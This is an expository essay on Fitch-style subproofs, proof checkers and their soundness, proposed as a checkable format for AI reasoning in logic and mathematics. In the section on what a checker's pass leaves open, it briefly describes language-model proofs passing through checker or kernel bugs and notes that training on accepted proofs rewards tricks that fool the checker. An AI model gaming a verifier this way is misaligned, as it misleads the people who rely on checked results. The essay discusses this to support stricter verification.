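# Fitch-style subproofs as a format for checkable AI reasoning in formal domains

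## Fitch proofs and the written reasoning of AI models

A Fitch proof is a logical argument written as a numbered list of lines, in which every temporary assumption opens an indented block. The writer can't use anything derived inside the block outside it until they give up the assumption and state what it led to. The format is named after the American logician Frederic Fitch, who presented it in a 1952 textbook, and it is still a common way to teach introductory logic. The writer labels each line with the rule and earlier lines that justify it, so a program called a proof checker can go through the list and accept or reject the proof.

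Given a mathematics problem, an AI language model often writes out its working at length and then gives the reader a tidier explanation. Checking that text by eye is slow, and errors are easy to miss in fluent prose. If the model's reasoning could be written as a Fitch proof, a program could track each assumption and check each inference. This approach makes most sense in logic and mathematics, where rules determine whether a step is correct, so the discussion here is limited to such domains.

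### A proof in six lines

eCampusOntario's *Conditional Derivations*, a chapter of an open logic textbook, takes its first example from Thomas Hobbes's defence of government. If we want to be safe, we should have a state that can protect us. If we should have such a state, we should give up some freedoms. Therefore, if we want to be safe, we should give up some freedoms. With P, Q and R for the three component statements and an arrow for "if … then", the proof looks like this:

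```
1 | P → Q        premise
2 | Q → R        premise
  |-------
3 |  | P         assumption
  |  |----
4 |  | Q         modus ponens, 1, 3
5 |  | R         modus ponens, 2, 4
6 | P → R        conditional derivation, 3–5
```

Lines 1 and 2 are premises, statements given at the start and available throughout the proof. Line 3 introduces P, "we want to be safe", as an assumption, a statement supposed temporarily to see what follows from it. P needs no justification because the writer isn't asserting it and the argument doesn't need it to be true. The second vertical bar marks the subproof that the assumption opens, from line 3 to line 5.

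The subproof uses modus ponens, the rule that B follows from "if A then B" and A. Lines 1 and 3 give Q, and lines 2 and 4 then give R. This proves R only under the assumption that P holds.

Line 6 returns to the outer bar, closes the subproof and concludes that if P, then R. Logicians call this step discharging the assumption. The conclusion no longer depends on P, so it would hold even if nobody wanted to be safe. Line 6 cites the whole subproof, 3–5, rather than individual lines as lines 4 and 5 do, because its justification is the derivation of R from P.

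The scope of an assumption is the part of the proof in which later lines may rely on it, here lines 3 to 5. Open Logic Project's *Basic rules for TFL*, a chapter on truth-functional logic from another open textbook, lets a line cite an individual line only if that line comes earlier and is not inside a subproof that has already closed. A line that meets both conditions is called accessible.

eCampusOntario shows why the restriction matters with an example that breaks it. The premises are "if you are Pope, you have a home in the Vatican" and "if you have a home in the Vatican, you hear church bells often". The same six lines prove that if you are Pope, you hear church bells often. A seventh line is then added at the outer level, "you are Pope", and justified as a repetition of line 3. The proof now reaches a false conclusion from true premises, although every other line is in order. Line 7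 repeats line 3 word for word, but the step is illegitimate because line 3 is in a closed block.

Subproofs can also contain subproofs. The natural way to prove "if P, then if Q then R" is to assume P, open an inner subproof that assumes Q, and derive R there under both assumptions. Closing the inner subproof gives "if Q then R", which still depends on P. Closing the outer subproof then gives the full conditional, which no longer depends on P. In *A fundamental non-classical logic*, Holliday (2023) builds this nesting into the definition of a proof, which is a sequence that begins with a formula and whose later members are either formulas or further proofs.

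### Cases, contradictions and arbitrary objects

Proving a conditional statement is the simplest use of a subproof. Proof by cases and proof by contradiction, which mathematicians use constantly, also need temporary assumptions. The following example from *fitch.sty*, the manual for a typesetting package (Selinger and Zach, 2023), shows that if P or Q is true and Q is false, then P is true. In the example, ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction.

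```
1 | P ∨ Q        premise
2 | ¬Q           premise
  |-------
3 |  | P         assumption
  |  |----
4 |  | P         repetition, 3
  |
5 |  | Q         assumption
  |  |----
6 |  | ¬Q        repetition, 2
7 |  | ⊥         contradiction, 5, 6
8 |  | P         from a contradiction, 7
9 | P            cases, 1, 3–4, 5–8
```

The first premise is an "or" statement that leaves open which of two possibilities holds, so the proof gives each its own subproof and reaches P in both. Line 9 then cites the premise and the two subproofs. The second case cannot arise, because assuming Q contradicts line 2, but standard logic lets any statement follow from a contradiction, so P still follows. The two subproofs are at the same depth but have separate scopes, so a line in the second may not use the assumption of the first.

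Proof by contradiction needs only one subproof. Suppose the premises are P → Q and ¬Q. The writer assumes P and derives Q by modus ponens, which contradicts ¬Q, then closes the subproof and concludes ¬P. A companion rule allows the writer to conclude P after deriving a contradiction from ¬P. As the Open Logic Project chapter notes, intuitionists (logicians who do not accept that every statement is either true or false) reject the companion rule. Whether a proof is correct therefore depends on the chosen set of rules.

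Proving a statement about everything of some kind requires a slightly different subproof. To prove that all numbers have a property, a mathematician writes "let *a* be any number" and reasons about *a*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) describes the Fitch version, a subproof that has no assumption at its head, only the letter *a* beside its bar. Earlier statements that mention *a* can't be copied into the subproof, so the reasoning can't rely on special facts about *a*. This kind of subproof restricts where a name can be used, while the earlier kind restricted where an assumption could be used.

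Line 6 of the proof by cases copied a premise into a subproof. This is harmless in mathematics, since an even number stays even whatever else one supposes, but it can fail in ordinary English. Holliday starts from the remark that either it's raining or it isn't, and it might be and it might not be. If a subproof supposes "it's raining" and copies in "it might not be raining", it then contains "it's raining and it might not be", which Holliday, following several linguists and philosophers, treats as a contradiction. The other case goes the same way, so the usual rules derive a contradiction from a remark that only expresses ignorance. Holliday blames the copying rule, because what "might" be so depends on what one is currently supposing. This is one reason to test the format first in formal domains, where the truth of a statement doesn't depend on suppositions in this way.

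### Where the format came from

Subproofs predate Fitch. In seminars in 1926, the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz pointed out that mathematicians prove things by making arbitrary assumptions and seeing where they lead, while the logical systems of the day derived formulas from a fixed set of axioms. According to Pelletier's *A History of Natural Deduction and Elementary Logic Textbooks*, Łukasiewicz set his students the project of building a logic that worked the way mathematicians do and yielded the same theorems as those systems. Stanisław Jaśkowski took up the project, presented a system to a mathematical congress in Lvov in 1927, and published in 1934. His earlier method drew a rectangle around each part of a proof that depended on a supposition, and no formula inside a finished rectangle could justify a line outside it. His 1934 paper mainly used a numbering scheme and covered the rectangle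 method only in a long footnote.

Gerhard Gentzen, a German logician who had no contact with the Polish group, published his own system in 1934–35 and gave the approach its name, natural deduction. He laid proofs out as trees, a format logicians still tend to prefer for technical work on proofs. The two systems prove the same things. Both men thought axiomatic logic was too far from mathematical practice, and both made the temporary assumption their central device.

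Fitch received his doctorate from Yale in 1934 with a dissertation on avoiding the logical paradoxes, and he taught there for nearly all of his career, according to the Whitehead Research Project's *Frederic B. Fitch (1908–1987)*. His textbook, *Symbolic Logic*, credited Jaśkowski and Gentzen with suggesting what he called the method of subordinate proofs. Hazen and Pelletier (2014), in *Gentzen and Jaśkowski Natural Deduction*, describe his graphical change as small, since he kept only the left side of Jaśkowski's rectangle and drew a short line under the assumption. It is less clear when he arrived at the method. The book's foreword implies that he had been teaching it for eleven years, while the preface dates the fundamental ideas to 1945–46.

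W. V. Quine had published such a textbook in 1950, before Fitch's, using columns of asterisks instead of bars. Pelletier notes that neither author ever referred to the other, even in later editions. Fitch's layout showed more clearly than Quine's asterisks did where one subproof ended and another at the same depth began. Over the following decades, many introductory textbooks adopted some version of Fitch's layout.

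Logic teachers then moved the format onto computers. *Language, Proof and Logic*, by Barker-Plummer, Barwise and Etchemendy, comes with Fitch, a program for writing and checking proofs, and Grade Grinder, an online service that marks students' exercises. Etchemendy began building such software in the 1980s. In Grade Grinder's first year, the Stanford News Service's *Internet grading service reduces tedium for teachers, students* reported that students got feedback by e-mail in seconds, while a human grader typically took a week or more. One instructor said that some of his students hated the software because it did not let them take the shortcuts they could take on paper. Free tools now do similar work. The Open Logic Project's *Natural deduction proof editor and checker* runs in a web browser, and Carnap, an open framework for teaching logic, is used in courses at dozens of colleges and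 universities. Leach-Krouse (2026), in *Carnap Ten Years Later*, draws lessons from Carnap's first decade.

Checkers for Fitch proofs existed before anyone thought of putting a language model's reasoning into this form, and they had been used for years on proofs by students, who make mistakes. But those students had agreed to use the format, while a language model writes prose by default.

### Working, argument and proof

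A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working toward an answer. The term covers two different kinds of writing, and a formal proof differs from both. The standard exercise of showing that if n² is even, then n is even can illustrate these differences.

A model's hidden working is the text it writes before it addresses the reader. Developers often show users only a summary of it, or nothing. For this exercise, the model might try n = 6 and n = 3, start an argument from prime factors, drop it, suppose that n is odd, do some algebra, check it again and decide that the argument is good enough. Much of this is a search for a proof, and the two trial values may have helped even though they prove nothing about numbers in general.

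The presented argument is the explanation offered with the answer: "Suppose n is odd, so n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Then n² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is odd. That contradicts our premise, so n is even." It is short, it leaves out the false start, and a mathematician would accept it. It also contains a subproof, which begins at "suppose" and ends at "so n is even", but no mark shows how far the supposition reaches. If a later paragraph used n = 2k + 1, nothing in the layout would show that the supposition no longer applied.

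A formal proof states all this in a fixed language. "n² is even" is the premise, "n is odd" is the assumption that opens a subproof, k has a limited scope, and each step of algebra cites a rule or an established fact. A model can write such a proof directly, or a second system can try to produce one from the presented argument. Either way, the proof is a new text, longer and much more explicit than the argument.

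A checker that accepts a formal proof has verified only that proof. Its verdict extends to the presented argument only if the argument matches the proof, and extending it to the hidden working requires much more.

### Two separate questions

In a formal domain, a program can check from the text alone whether each step of a trace follows from what came before. Researchers need experiments on the model to measure a separate property called faithfulness. This is the degree to which a trace reflects the process inside the model that caused its answer.

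Whether a written proof is valid and whether it shows how the model reached its answer are separate questions. If the Hobbes pattern appeared many times in a model's training data, the model may immediately classify the argument as valid, then write the six lines because the user asked for a proof. Every line follows, but none of them affected the verdict. Another model may work through the problem line by line, use an assumption after its subproof has closed, and reach a false conclusion. Its proof fails the check but accurately records the mistake, so it may be more useful than the first proof to someone trying to understand the model.

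The two questions are easy to confuse because the founders of natural deduction presented it as lifelike. Gentzen wanted a system that "comes as close as possible to actual reasoning". Hazen and Pelletier go further and argue that the Jaśkowski–Fitch layout captures what reasoning is like from the inside better than Gentzen's trees do. Their example is proof by cases. Someone who believes "A or B" comes to believe C by noticing that C can be derived from A and also from B, while believing neither A nor B outright. A Fitch proof records this by citing two subproofs in its last line. In a tree, the same step looks like inferring C from two copies of C.

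That is a fair point about human reflection, but it rests on introspection, and the matter is unsettled even for people. Pelletier says that psychologists' results on how untrained people reason are far from universally accepted. The argument carries little weight for a neural network. Gentzen and Jaśkowski modelled their systems on the way mathematicians argue on paper, and language models have learned from a great deal of such writing. A model could therefore reproduce the form very well while computing its answers in a quite different way.

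## How a program checks a Fitch proof and what a pass guarantees

A fairly short program can decide whether a Fitch proof is valid. It only tests whether each line fits the rule and earlier lines that the writer cites for it, so it doesn't have to find the proof or have any information about the subject.

### The checking procedure

unicode-fol-kit's *Source code for unicode_fol_kit.atp.fitch* is a working checker written in Python. The procedure below follows its main steps.

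1. Parse the formulas. The program turns each formula into a tree, so that P → (Q → R) becomes an arrow with P on its left and a smaller arrow on its right. Text that doesn't form a formula fails here.
2. Keep a stack of open assumptions, a list that grows and shrinks at one end. An assumption goes onto the stack when its subproof opens and comes off when the subproof closes. The program stores a copy of the stack with each line. Each entry is a label for a particular subproof, since two separate subproofs may assume the same formula.
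3. Test that each cited line is accessible. The program checks that the line comes earlier and then compares two stored stacks: the cited line's stack must match the beginning of the current line's stack.
4. Match the line to its rule. For modus ponens, the line must cite two others. One must be a conditional, the other must be exactly its left side, and the new formula must be exactly its right side.
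5. At a discharge, pop the stack and check the form of the conclusion. A line that concludes "if F then G" must cite a closed subproof that starts by assuming F and ends with G. A line that concludes "not F" must cite one that starts with F and ends in a contradiction. Proof by cases needs an "or" statement and two subproofs, one for each half, that both end in the new line.

If every line passes, the program reports that the last line at the outer level follows from the premises. Otherwise it names the first line that fails and gives the reason.

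The program must also identify where each subproof begins and ends. Carnap's *Natural deduction in the original forall x systems* describes a format in which deeper indentation opens a subproof and a return to the earlier indentation closes it. A line of two dashes separates neighbouring subproofs at the same depth. Without it, the two cases in a proof by cases would run together into one block.

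A checker could do without citations. Holliday leaves line numbers and rule names out of his official definition of a proof and notes that an algorithm can still decide whether something is a proof. The algorithm could try each rule on each combination of earlier lines. Citations make that search unnecessary and record which inference the writer intended, which helps when a step is wrong.

The checker matches each step to its rule literally. In unicode-fol-kit, for example, a line that joins P and Q into "P and Q" must cite P before Q. A checker this strict rejects many steps that a mathematician would accept, so a rejection means only that the text isn't a proof under these rules. The conclusion may still follow from the premises.

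### A leaked assumption

The accessibility test catches the mistake in the earlier example about the Pope. The same mistake can hide inside an ordinary modus ponens step. Suppose that someone adds a seventh line to the proof based on Hobbes's argument:

```
1 | P → Q        premise
2 | Q → R        premise
  |-------
3 |  | P         assumption
  |  |----
4 |  | Q         modus ponens, 1, 3
5 |  | R         modus ponens, 2, 4
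6 | P → R        conditional derivation, 3–5
7 | R            modus ponens, 3, 6
```

The program goes through it as follows.

| Line | Open assumptions | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | none | premises need no support | pass |
| 3 | P | an assumption needs no support | pass |
| 4 | P | 1 and 3 are accessible; P → Q and P give Q | pass |
| 5 | P | 2 and 4 are accessible; Q → R and Q give R | pass |
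| 6 | none | subproof 3–5 has closed, starts with P and ends with R | pass |
| 7 | none | 6 is accessible, but 3 is not | fail |

Line 7 has the right shape for modus ponens, because P → R and P give R, so a program that tested only the shapes of formulas would accept it. The step is invalid because P, which was on the stack at line 3, has since come off. For this error, unicode-fol-kit reports that the cited line "lies inside a closed subproof".

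The program must reject line 7 because R can be false while both premises are true. This happens when P, Q and R are all false, since in standard logic a conditional is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. Line 6 doesn't have this problem, because P → R is also true in that case.

### Why the accepted lines follow

Soundness is the property that whatever the checker accepts really follows from the premises. The argument for it rests on one statement that stays true all the way down the page: each line follows from the premises together with the assumptions open at that line. The lecture notes in University of Waterloo's *Soundness Theorem* write this as

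Γ ∪ Aₖ ⊨ φₖ

Here Γ is the set of premises, Aₖ is the set of assumptions open at line k, and φₖ is the formula on line k. The sign ⊨ means that the formula on its right is true in every situation where all the formulas on its left are true.

The proof is by induction on the line number and shows that if the statement holds for all earlier lines, it also holds for the next one.

A premise follows from Γ because it belongs to Γ. An assumption follows from Aₖ because it has just joined Aₖ.

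Suppose line k applies modus ponens to lines i and j. Each cited line follows from the premises Γ and the assumptions open at that line. Because both lines are accessible from line k, those assumptions are all in Aₖ, the set of assumptions open at line k. Any situation that makes Γ and Aₖ true therefore makes both cited lines true, and so makes line k true.

For a conditional, the subproof starts with F and ends with G. At its last line, the open assumptions are those of the outer proof plus F, so G follows from Γ, Aₖ and F. Whenever everything in Γ and Aₖ is true, "if F then G" is also true, because either F is true and so is G, or F is false and the conditional is true anyway. The conditional therefore follows from Γ and Aₖ alone, which justifies popping F off the stack.

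The argument for the other rules is similar. No assumptions are open at the last line of the proof, so the conclusion follows from the premises alone. The leaked assumption breaks the induction at the modus ponens step. P is open at line 3 but not at line 7, so line 3 need not be true in every situation where the premises and the assumptions open at line 7 are true.

A line in a Fitch proof can depend only on the premises and assumptions open at that line, but it need not depend on all of them. For example, a premise copied into a subproof doesn't depend on the subproof's assumption, although that assumption is open there. Halvorson writes in *Dependency and Scope* that a Fitch line's dependencies are "bounded, but not determined" by the subproofs around it.

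### Restrictions on names

Scope isn't enough once a proof contains statements about everything or something of a kind. In notes on common mistakes, Harvey Mudd College gives an invalid proof in which every citation is accessible. It is redrawn here with ∀x for "for every x":

```
1 | ∀x (P(x) ∨ Q(x))         premise
  |-------------------
2 | P(a) ∨ Q(a)              from 1, with a for x
3 |  | P(a)                  assumption
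  |  |------
4 |  | ∀x P(x)               generalisation, 3   (wrong)
5 |  | ∀x P(x) ∨ ∀x Q(x)     from 4
  |
6 |  | Q(a)                  assumption
  |  |------
7 |  | ∀x Q(x)               generalisation, 6   (wrong)
8 |  | ∀x P(x) ∨ ∀x Q(x)     from 7
9 | ∀x P(x) ∨ ∀x Q(x)        cases, 2, 3–5, 6–8
```

Let x range over the whole numbers, and let P mean "is even" and Q mean "is odd". The premise is then true, because every whole number is even or odd. The conclusion is false, because it means that either all whole numbers are even or all are odd. The proof goes wrong at line 4, which generalises from *a*. That step is valid only if *a* could be any number, but *a* is assumed to be even at line 3.

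Checkers block this with restrictions on the name. In the system Carnap describes, the name may not occur in any premise, in any open assumption, or in the general statement itself. Without the last restriction, "Ann is as tall as Ann" would yield "everyone is as tall as Ann", by replacing the name in one place and keeping it in the other.

A similar condition governs reasoning from "something has property P". The writer opens a subproof, supposes that *a* has P, derives a conclusion and carries it out of the subproof. The name *a* must be new, and the conclusion may not mention it. Without this condition, a writer could start from "some number is even", suppose "three is even", repeat that as the conclusion and carry it out of the subproof.

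These conditions supply the missing step in the soundness proof. If neither the premises nor the open assumptions mention *a*, they stay true whatever *a* refers to. Any formula about *a* that follows from them must then also be true whatever *a* refers to, so the general statement holds. In the invalid proof, the open assumption becomes false if *a* refers to 5 instead of 4, so the general statement does not follow.

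The details are easy to get wrong. Suppose a program let the writer assume P(*a*) at the head of a subproof that should introduce only the letter *a*. When the subproof closed, the program would remove that assumption from the stack before looking for *a* among the open assumptions. The writer could then prove, from no premises, that everything has property P. The source code of unicode-fol-kit contains an explicit test against this.

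Replacing one variable with another can also cause an error. "For every x there is some y greater than x" is true of the whole numbers, but replacing x with y gives "there is some y greater than y", which is false. The new y is now bound by "some y". Lecture notes from Dalhousie University show how to prevent this by renaming the inner variable before making the replacement.

Systems also differ in how they state the conditions. A Stanford rule sheet bans the name everywhere outside the subproof, while Carnap checks only the premises and assumptions that the writer used. Leach-Krouse, who built Carnap, found that nearly every Fitch system has its own conventions here and that some needed special code. A proof can therefore pass one checker and fail another even when both checkers are sound, so a model's proofs need to follow the rules of the checker being used.

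### The cost of checking

For most rules, the work of checking grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Each line cites at most three items. If a proof has n lines, formulas of at most L symbols, and subproofs nested at most d deep, comparing formulas takes about L steps and comparing stacks about d, so the total is around n × (L + d), times a small constant. A proof with 1,000 lines, 50-symbol formulas and subproofs ten deep needs tens or hundreds of thousands of elementary comparisons, which a laptop does in well under a second. Generalisation takes somewhat more work, because the program has to search the premises and open assumptions for the name.

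Deciding from scratch whether a conclusion follows can take far more computation than checking a written proof, which doesn't require a truth table. A truth table for a problem with 30 sentence letters has over a billion rows, and each extra letter doubles the number. Other methods are often much faster, but no known method is fast on every problem.

Programs can also check much larger collections of proofs quickly if the format is suited to machine checking. Metamath Zero is a language designed so that a small program can verify proofs in essentially linear time. Leach-Krouse reports that its checker verifies a whole library of set-theoretic mathematics, including 71 theorems from a well-known list of 100, in under 200 milliseconds.

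A checker that relies on search can run slowly and accept proofs that skip steps. Carnap originally matched lines to rules with a general-purpose search algorithm, which made new proof systems easy to add but caused bugs and slowdowns. For steps that replace equals by equals, unicode-fol-kit calls Z3, a solver, or program that uses search to decide whether formulas entail another formula or contradict each other. The kit's code checks only whether the new line follows from the two cited lines, so it would accept a much larger inference labelled as an equality step. That inference would still be valid if Z3 is correct, but the written proof would no longer show each step, and the running time would depend on how hard the problem was for Z3.

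### NDL and its assumption base

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, use a different design, a proof language called NDL that Arkoudas defined. They wanted a language small enough to explain in a short prompt, so that they could test language models on it. NDL has no line numbers. Its checker evaluates a proof much as a computer evaluates an expression, and returns either a conclusion or an error.

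The program always evaluates a proof against an assumption base, a finite set of formulas that the proof may take for granted at that point. The base starts with the premises. I(D, β) is the result of evaluating a proof D against a base β. Proofs come in three forms.

- A rule application names a rule and the formulas it uses. Modus ponens on P → Q and P returns Q if both formulas are in β, and an error if either is missing. NDL has 24 built-in rules, and a few of them need nothing from the base. The law of excluded middle, for example, returns "p or not p" for any formula p.
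- A composition, {D₁; D₂; …}, runs several proofs in order. The checker evaluates D₁ against β, adds its conclusion to the base, evaluates D₂ against the larger base, and so on. The last conclusion becomes the conclusion of the whole.
- A conditional proof, "assume p D", evaluates its body D against β with p added. If the body returns q, the whole returns p → q. If the body produces an error, so does the whole.

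The Hobbes argument looks like this in NDL, where "==>" is the arrow and "mp" is modus ponens:

```
assert premise-1 := (P ==> Q)
assert premise-2 := (Q ==> R)
assume P {
  Q BY mp on premise-1, P;
  R BY mp on premise-2, Q
}
```

The base begins as {P → Q, Q → R}. Inside the subproof's braces, it also contains P. The first step returns Q, which joins the base, and the next step returns R. The conditional proof then returns P → R. The text before "BY" gives each step's expected result, and the checker reports an error if the step produces something else.

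The checker evaluates any step after the closing brace against the two premises plus P → R. P, Q and R aren't in that set, because the checker used the larger base only to evaluate the body. The step "R BY mp on (P ==> R), P" would leak the assumption P from the subproof, and it fails because P is missing. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this a logic error, as distinct from a syntax error, such as a missing brace, or a structural error, such as giving a rule the wrong number of formulas. A leaked assumption is much more informative than a missing brace for anyone studying a model's mistakes.

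NDL steps cite formulas, while Fitch steps cite lines. Both policies are sound, but the difference occasionally changes the verdict. If P were also a premise, the NDL step would pass because P would be in the base. A Fitch checker would still reject a citation of line 3, and the writer would have to cite the premise instead.

Proof by cases also differs slightly, because the "cases" rule combines an "or" statement with two conditionals rather than with two subproofs. A worked example in the paper derives "B or D" from A → B, ¬A → C and C → D. It obtains "A or not A" from excluded middle, then derives "B or D" first by assuming A and again by assuming ¬A. These two proofs return the conditionals that the rule combines with "A or not A".

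NDL is sound, meaning that if I(D, β) returns p, then p follows from β. It is also complete, meaning that every consequence of β has an NDL proof. The soundness argument is again an induction, but over how a proof is built from smaller proofs, and the base β replaces the premises and open assumptions of the earlier argument. NDL covers only propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", so it needs no conditions on names.

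To score models, the two researchers use a tolerant checker that overlooks minor surface deviations and reports the first substantive error. They argue that strict checking would fail many models for clerical slips and hide differences in how well they reason. Tolerant checking is reasonable for a test of ability, but it complicates an audit, because a pass applies to the proof as the program interpreted it, and the proof as written may still break the rules.

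### What a pass leaves open

A pass establishes that the conclusion is true if the premises are true, but not that the premises are true. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) illustrates this with a small test on proofs about computer models of a game. It compared a checker written in Python with a procedure based on Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a program can check. Both rejected all 12 invalid proofs, but missed all 18 cases in which the model contained a wrong rule of the game and all six in which a theorem concerned the wrong goal or the wrong version of the model. Better checkers wouldn't have caught these errors, because the proofs themselves were valid.

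If the premises contradict each other, a proof can reach any conclusion and still pass. In the same test, a separate audit flagged six theorems whose flaws would not have shown up in a line-by-line check of the proof. These theorems held only because nothing could satisfy their premises or because the set of starting positions was empty.

The premises in the proof must come from the original problem. If a model writes the whole file, it could add a premise that makes the proof easier, and the checker would accept it. It is safer to fix the premises and conclusion in advance and let the model supply only the steps between them.

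A pass also doesn't guarantee that the formulas mean what the writer intended. In the Hobbes proof, Q stands for "we should have a state that can protect us". If the first premise is plausible only for a modest police force and the second only for an all-powerful government, the English argument fails, but the proof still passes because it uses Q for both. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library on the theory of machine learning, calls a successful proof of a wrongly stated theorem the most dangerous failure its developers met. They caught three false statements that had survived several rounds of review by the AI system helping them. The system kept leaving the proofs unfinished and proposing larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. A sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement from true premises, so repeated failure to finish a proof can be a sign that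 the statement is false. There may be no such sign when a statement is true but differs from the intended one, because its proof may pass at the first attempt.

Finally, the checker itself can be wrong, because the soundness proof covers the rules on paper and a programmer can implement them incorrectly. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that trust in a Lean proof is trust "modulo" the correctness of the kernel, the small core program that does Lean's essential checking. A soundness bug lets someone prove a falsehood, and from it any statement.

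Such faults turned up repeatedly in 2026. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that passed Lean's kernel by exploiting a bug. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a falsehood, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report. The September release notes for Lean (2026) describe three more faults, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. One was in how the kernel reused earlier results, so the outcome of a check could depend on the order in which checks were run.

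All three September faults needed specially constructed input, so someone checking their own honest work was unlikely to hit one. Proofs from an AI model deserve more suspicion, because training that rewards a model for every accepted proof also rewards any trick that makes the checker accept a bad one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that at least three proofs written by a language model counted as successes because of a bug, since fixed, in the software around the kernel. The paper recommends the strictest available checking wherever proofs serve as a training signal.

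Running a second, independently written checker helps but isn't a complete defence. According to the July release notes for Lean (2026), an outside checker called nanoda didn't share the kernel's bug. But Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Nanoda also accepted the bogus proof involved in one of the September faults.

A machine can also check the soundness argument itself. *Natural Deduction Assistant (NaDeA)* (2019) describes a teaching program whose developers proved its rules sound and complete in more than 4,000 lines of Isabelle, another proof assistant. The web program that students use has not been verified this way, so a student who doubts a result can export the finished proof and have Isabelle check it again, as *Isabelle/HOL as a Meta-Language for Teaching Logic* (2020) explains.

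Carnap's original design was weaker because its server recorded the verdict sent by the student's browser and never rechecked the proof. In his redesign, Leach-Krouse separates the elaborate software that helps people write proofs from a small program that verifies the result. He wants the verifier to be small enough for one person to understand fully. A checker for propositional Fitch proofs can be nearly that small, because it needs little more than a parser, a stack and a table of rules.

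## Other ways to record which assumptions a line depends on

The lines of a Fitch proof don't list their own assumptions, so a checker needs a stack to work them out from each line's position. Logicians have recorded this information in several other ways, and the choice affects what a program must read and what a person can see.

### Lists of assumption numbers

Zach (2016), in *Natural Deduction for the Sheffer Stroke and Peirce's Arrow*, describes a style due to Patrick Suppes and E. J. Lemmon, in which the writer puts a list of assumptions beside each line. Lemmon treats a premise as an assumption that the writer never discharges, so the proof of P → R has three assumptions:

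```
1        (1) P → Q     assumption
2        (2) Q → R     assumption
3        (3) P         assumption
1, 3     (4) Q         modus ponens, 1, 3
1, 2, 3  (5) R         modus ponens, 2, 4
1, 2     (6) P → R     conditional proof, 3, 5
```

The numbers on the far left list the assumptions each line depends on. Modus ponens merges the lists of the two cited lines, and conditional proof removes the discharged assumption, so 3 is missing at line 6. To check a line, a program reads the cited lines and their lists. The cited lines can be anywhere earlier in the proof.

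In this format, the leaked assumption appears in the line's list. If someone adds R as line 7, by modus ponens from lines 3 and 6, the line is correct as long as its list is 1, 2, 3, but it doesn't prove R from the two premises alone. A Fitch checker rejects line 7, while a Lemmon checker must compare the last line's list with the permitted premises to catch the error.

Lemmon's lists are exact, unlike Fitch's bars, but they are redundant. Halvorson proves that a program can rebuild the whole column of lists from the rules and citations. He suggests that the column's purpose is to make students calculate the dependencies.

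In an AI reasoning trace written as a flat list, each step cites earlier steps, but no step can be marked as holding only under an assumption. The model would only need to mark each assumption, and each step that discharges one, for a program to compute which assumptions each line depends on.

Lemmon's format is also more flexible than Fitch's. Zach considers a connective that means "not both A and B". The natural way to prove such a statement is to assume A and B together, derive a contradiction and discharge both. Lemmon's format allows this without change, but a Fitch system must either allow a subproof with two assumptions or relax its rule about where a subproof's last line may be.

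The drawback is that a reader has to look up the numbers. The list beside line 5 shows exactly which assumptions R depends on, but the reader can't see at a glance where the reasoning under P begins and ends.

### Trees and sequents

Gentzen's trees put the conclusion at the bottom and the formulas that support it above:

```
            P → Q    [P]¹
            -------------  modus ponens
  Q → R           Q
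  -----------------  modus ponens
          R
      ---------  conditional derivation, discharging 1
        P → R
```

The brackets and the numeral 1 link the assumption P to the step that discharges it. A reader can see immediately that R comes from Q and Q → R. The scope of P is harder to see, and *Lecture notes on the lambda calculus* (2008) calls this a weakness of the notation. A program can check modus ponens by reading only the formulas directly above the line, but to check generalisation, it has to search up to the top of the tree for open assumptions that mention the name being generalised.

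Trees can also become very large, because a formula that the proof uses twice must appear twice, along with everything above it. Hazen and Pelletier note that converting a numbered proof into a tree can increase its size exponentially. Suppose a proof uses A₀ twice to derive A₁, then A₁ twice to derive A₂, and so on up to A₂₀. The numbered proof needs only a few lines for each stage, but the corresponding tree contains over a million copies of A₀.

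Another option is to write out the assumptions in full on every line. Logicians call such a line a sequent. With Γ for the two premises and ⊢ for "proves", the example becomes:

```
1  Γ, P ⊢ P          hypothesis
2  Γ, P ⊢ P → Q      hypothesis
3  Γ, P ⊢ Q          modus ponens, 1, 2
4  Γ, P ⊢ Q → R      hypothesis
5  Γ, P ⊢ R          modus ponens, 3, 4
6  Γ ⊢ P → R         conditional derivation, 5
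```

Each line is now a complete claim, so someone could check the step in lines 3, 4 and 5 without seeing the rest of the proof. Lemmon's numbers are essentially shorthand for these lists, and Pavlović's *Translating a Suppes-Lemmon Style Natural Deduction into a Sequent Calculus* gives a straightforward procedure for converting one into the other.

The drawback is repetition. Half the lines above only restate something already assumed. Miranda-Perea, Linares-Arévalo and Aliseda (2015), in *How to prove it in Natural Deduction*, give an 11-line example in which six lines do this. They say that these steps don't reflect natural reasoning and make the format less convenient than Fitch's. According to *Gentzen-Prawitz Natural Deduction as a Teaching Tool* (2009), sequents also emphasize provability rather than proofs.

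Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that sequents can represent hypothetical reasoning but lose its nesting, which they consider a defining feature of how people reason from assumptions. They compare sequents to assembly language, which can express any algorithm but has no nested blocks to show how the algorithm is organised.

The line "Γ, P, Q ⊢ R" doesn't show whether the writer supposed P or Q first. The order doesn't affect whether R follows, but it can matter to a reader, for example when Q is one of two cases that arise only because of P.

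### Proof graphs and parallel checking

A proof graph represents a proof without putting its lines in order. Each formula is a node, and each inference connects the formulas it uses to the formula it produces. Oswald and Rozek (2023), in *Parallel Verification of Natural Deduction Proof Graphs*, built a checker for graphs whose nodes contain only formulas. The checker computes each node's assumptions as it verifies the proof.

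It first sorts the nodes into layers. Assumptions, including premises, go into layer 0. Every other node goes one layer after the latest of the nodes it uses. The example has four layers:

| Layer | Formula | Computed assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P → Q, Q → R and P | each formula depends on itself |
| 1 | Q | P → Q, P |
| 2 | R | P → Q, Q → R, P |
| 3 | P → R | P → Q, Q → R |

A node never depends on another node in its own layer, so several processors can check a layer's nodes at the same time. They must all finish before any of them starts on the next layer.

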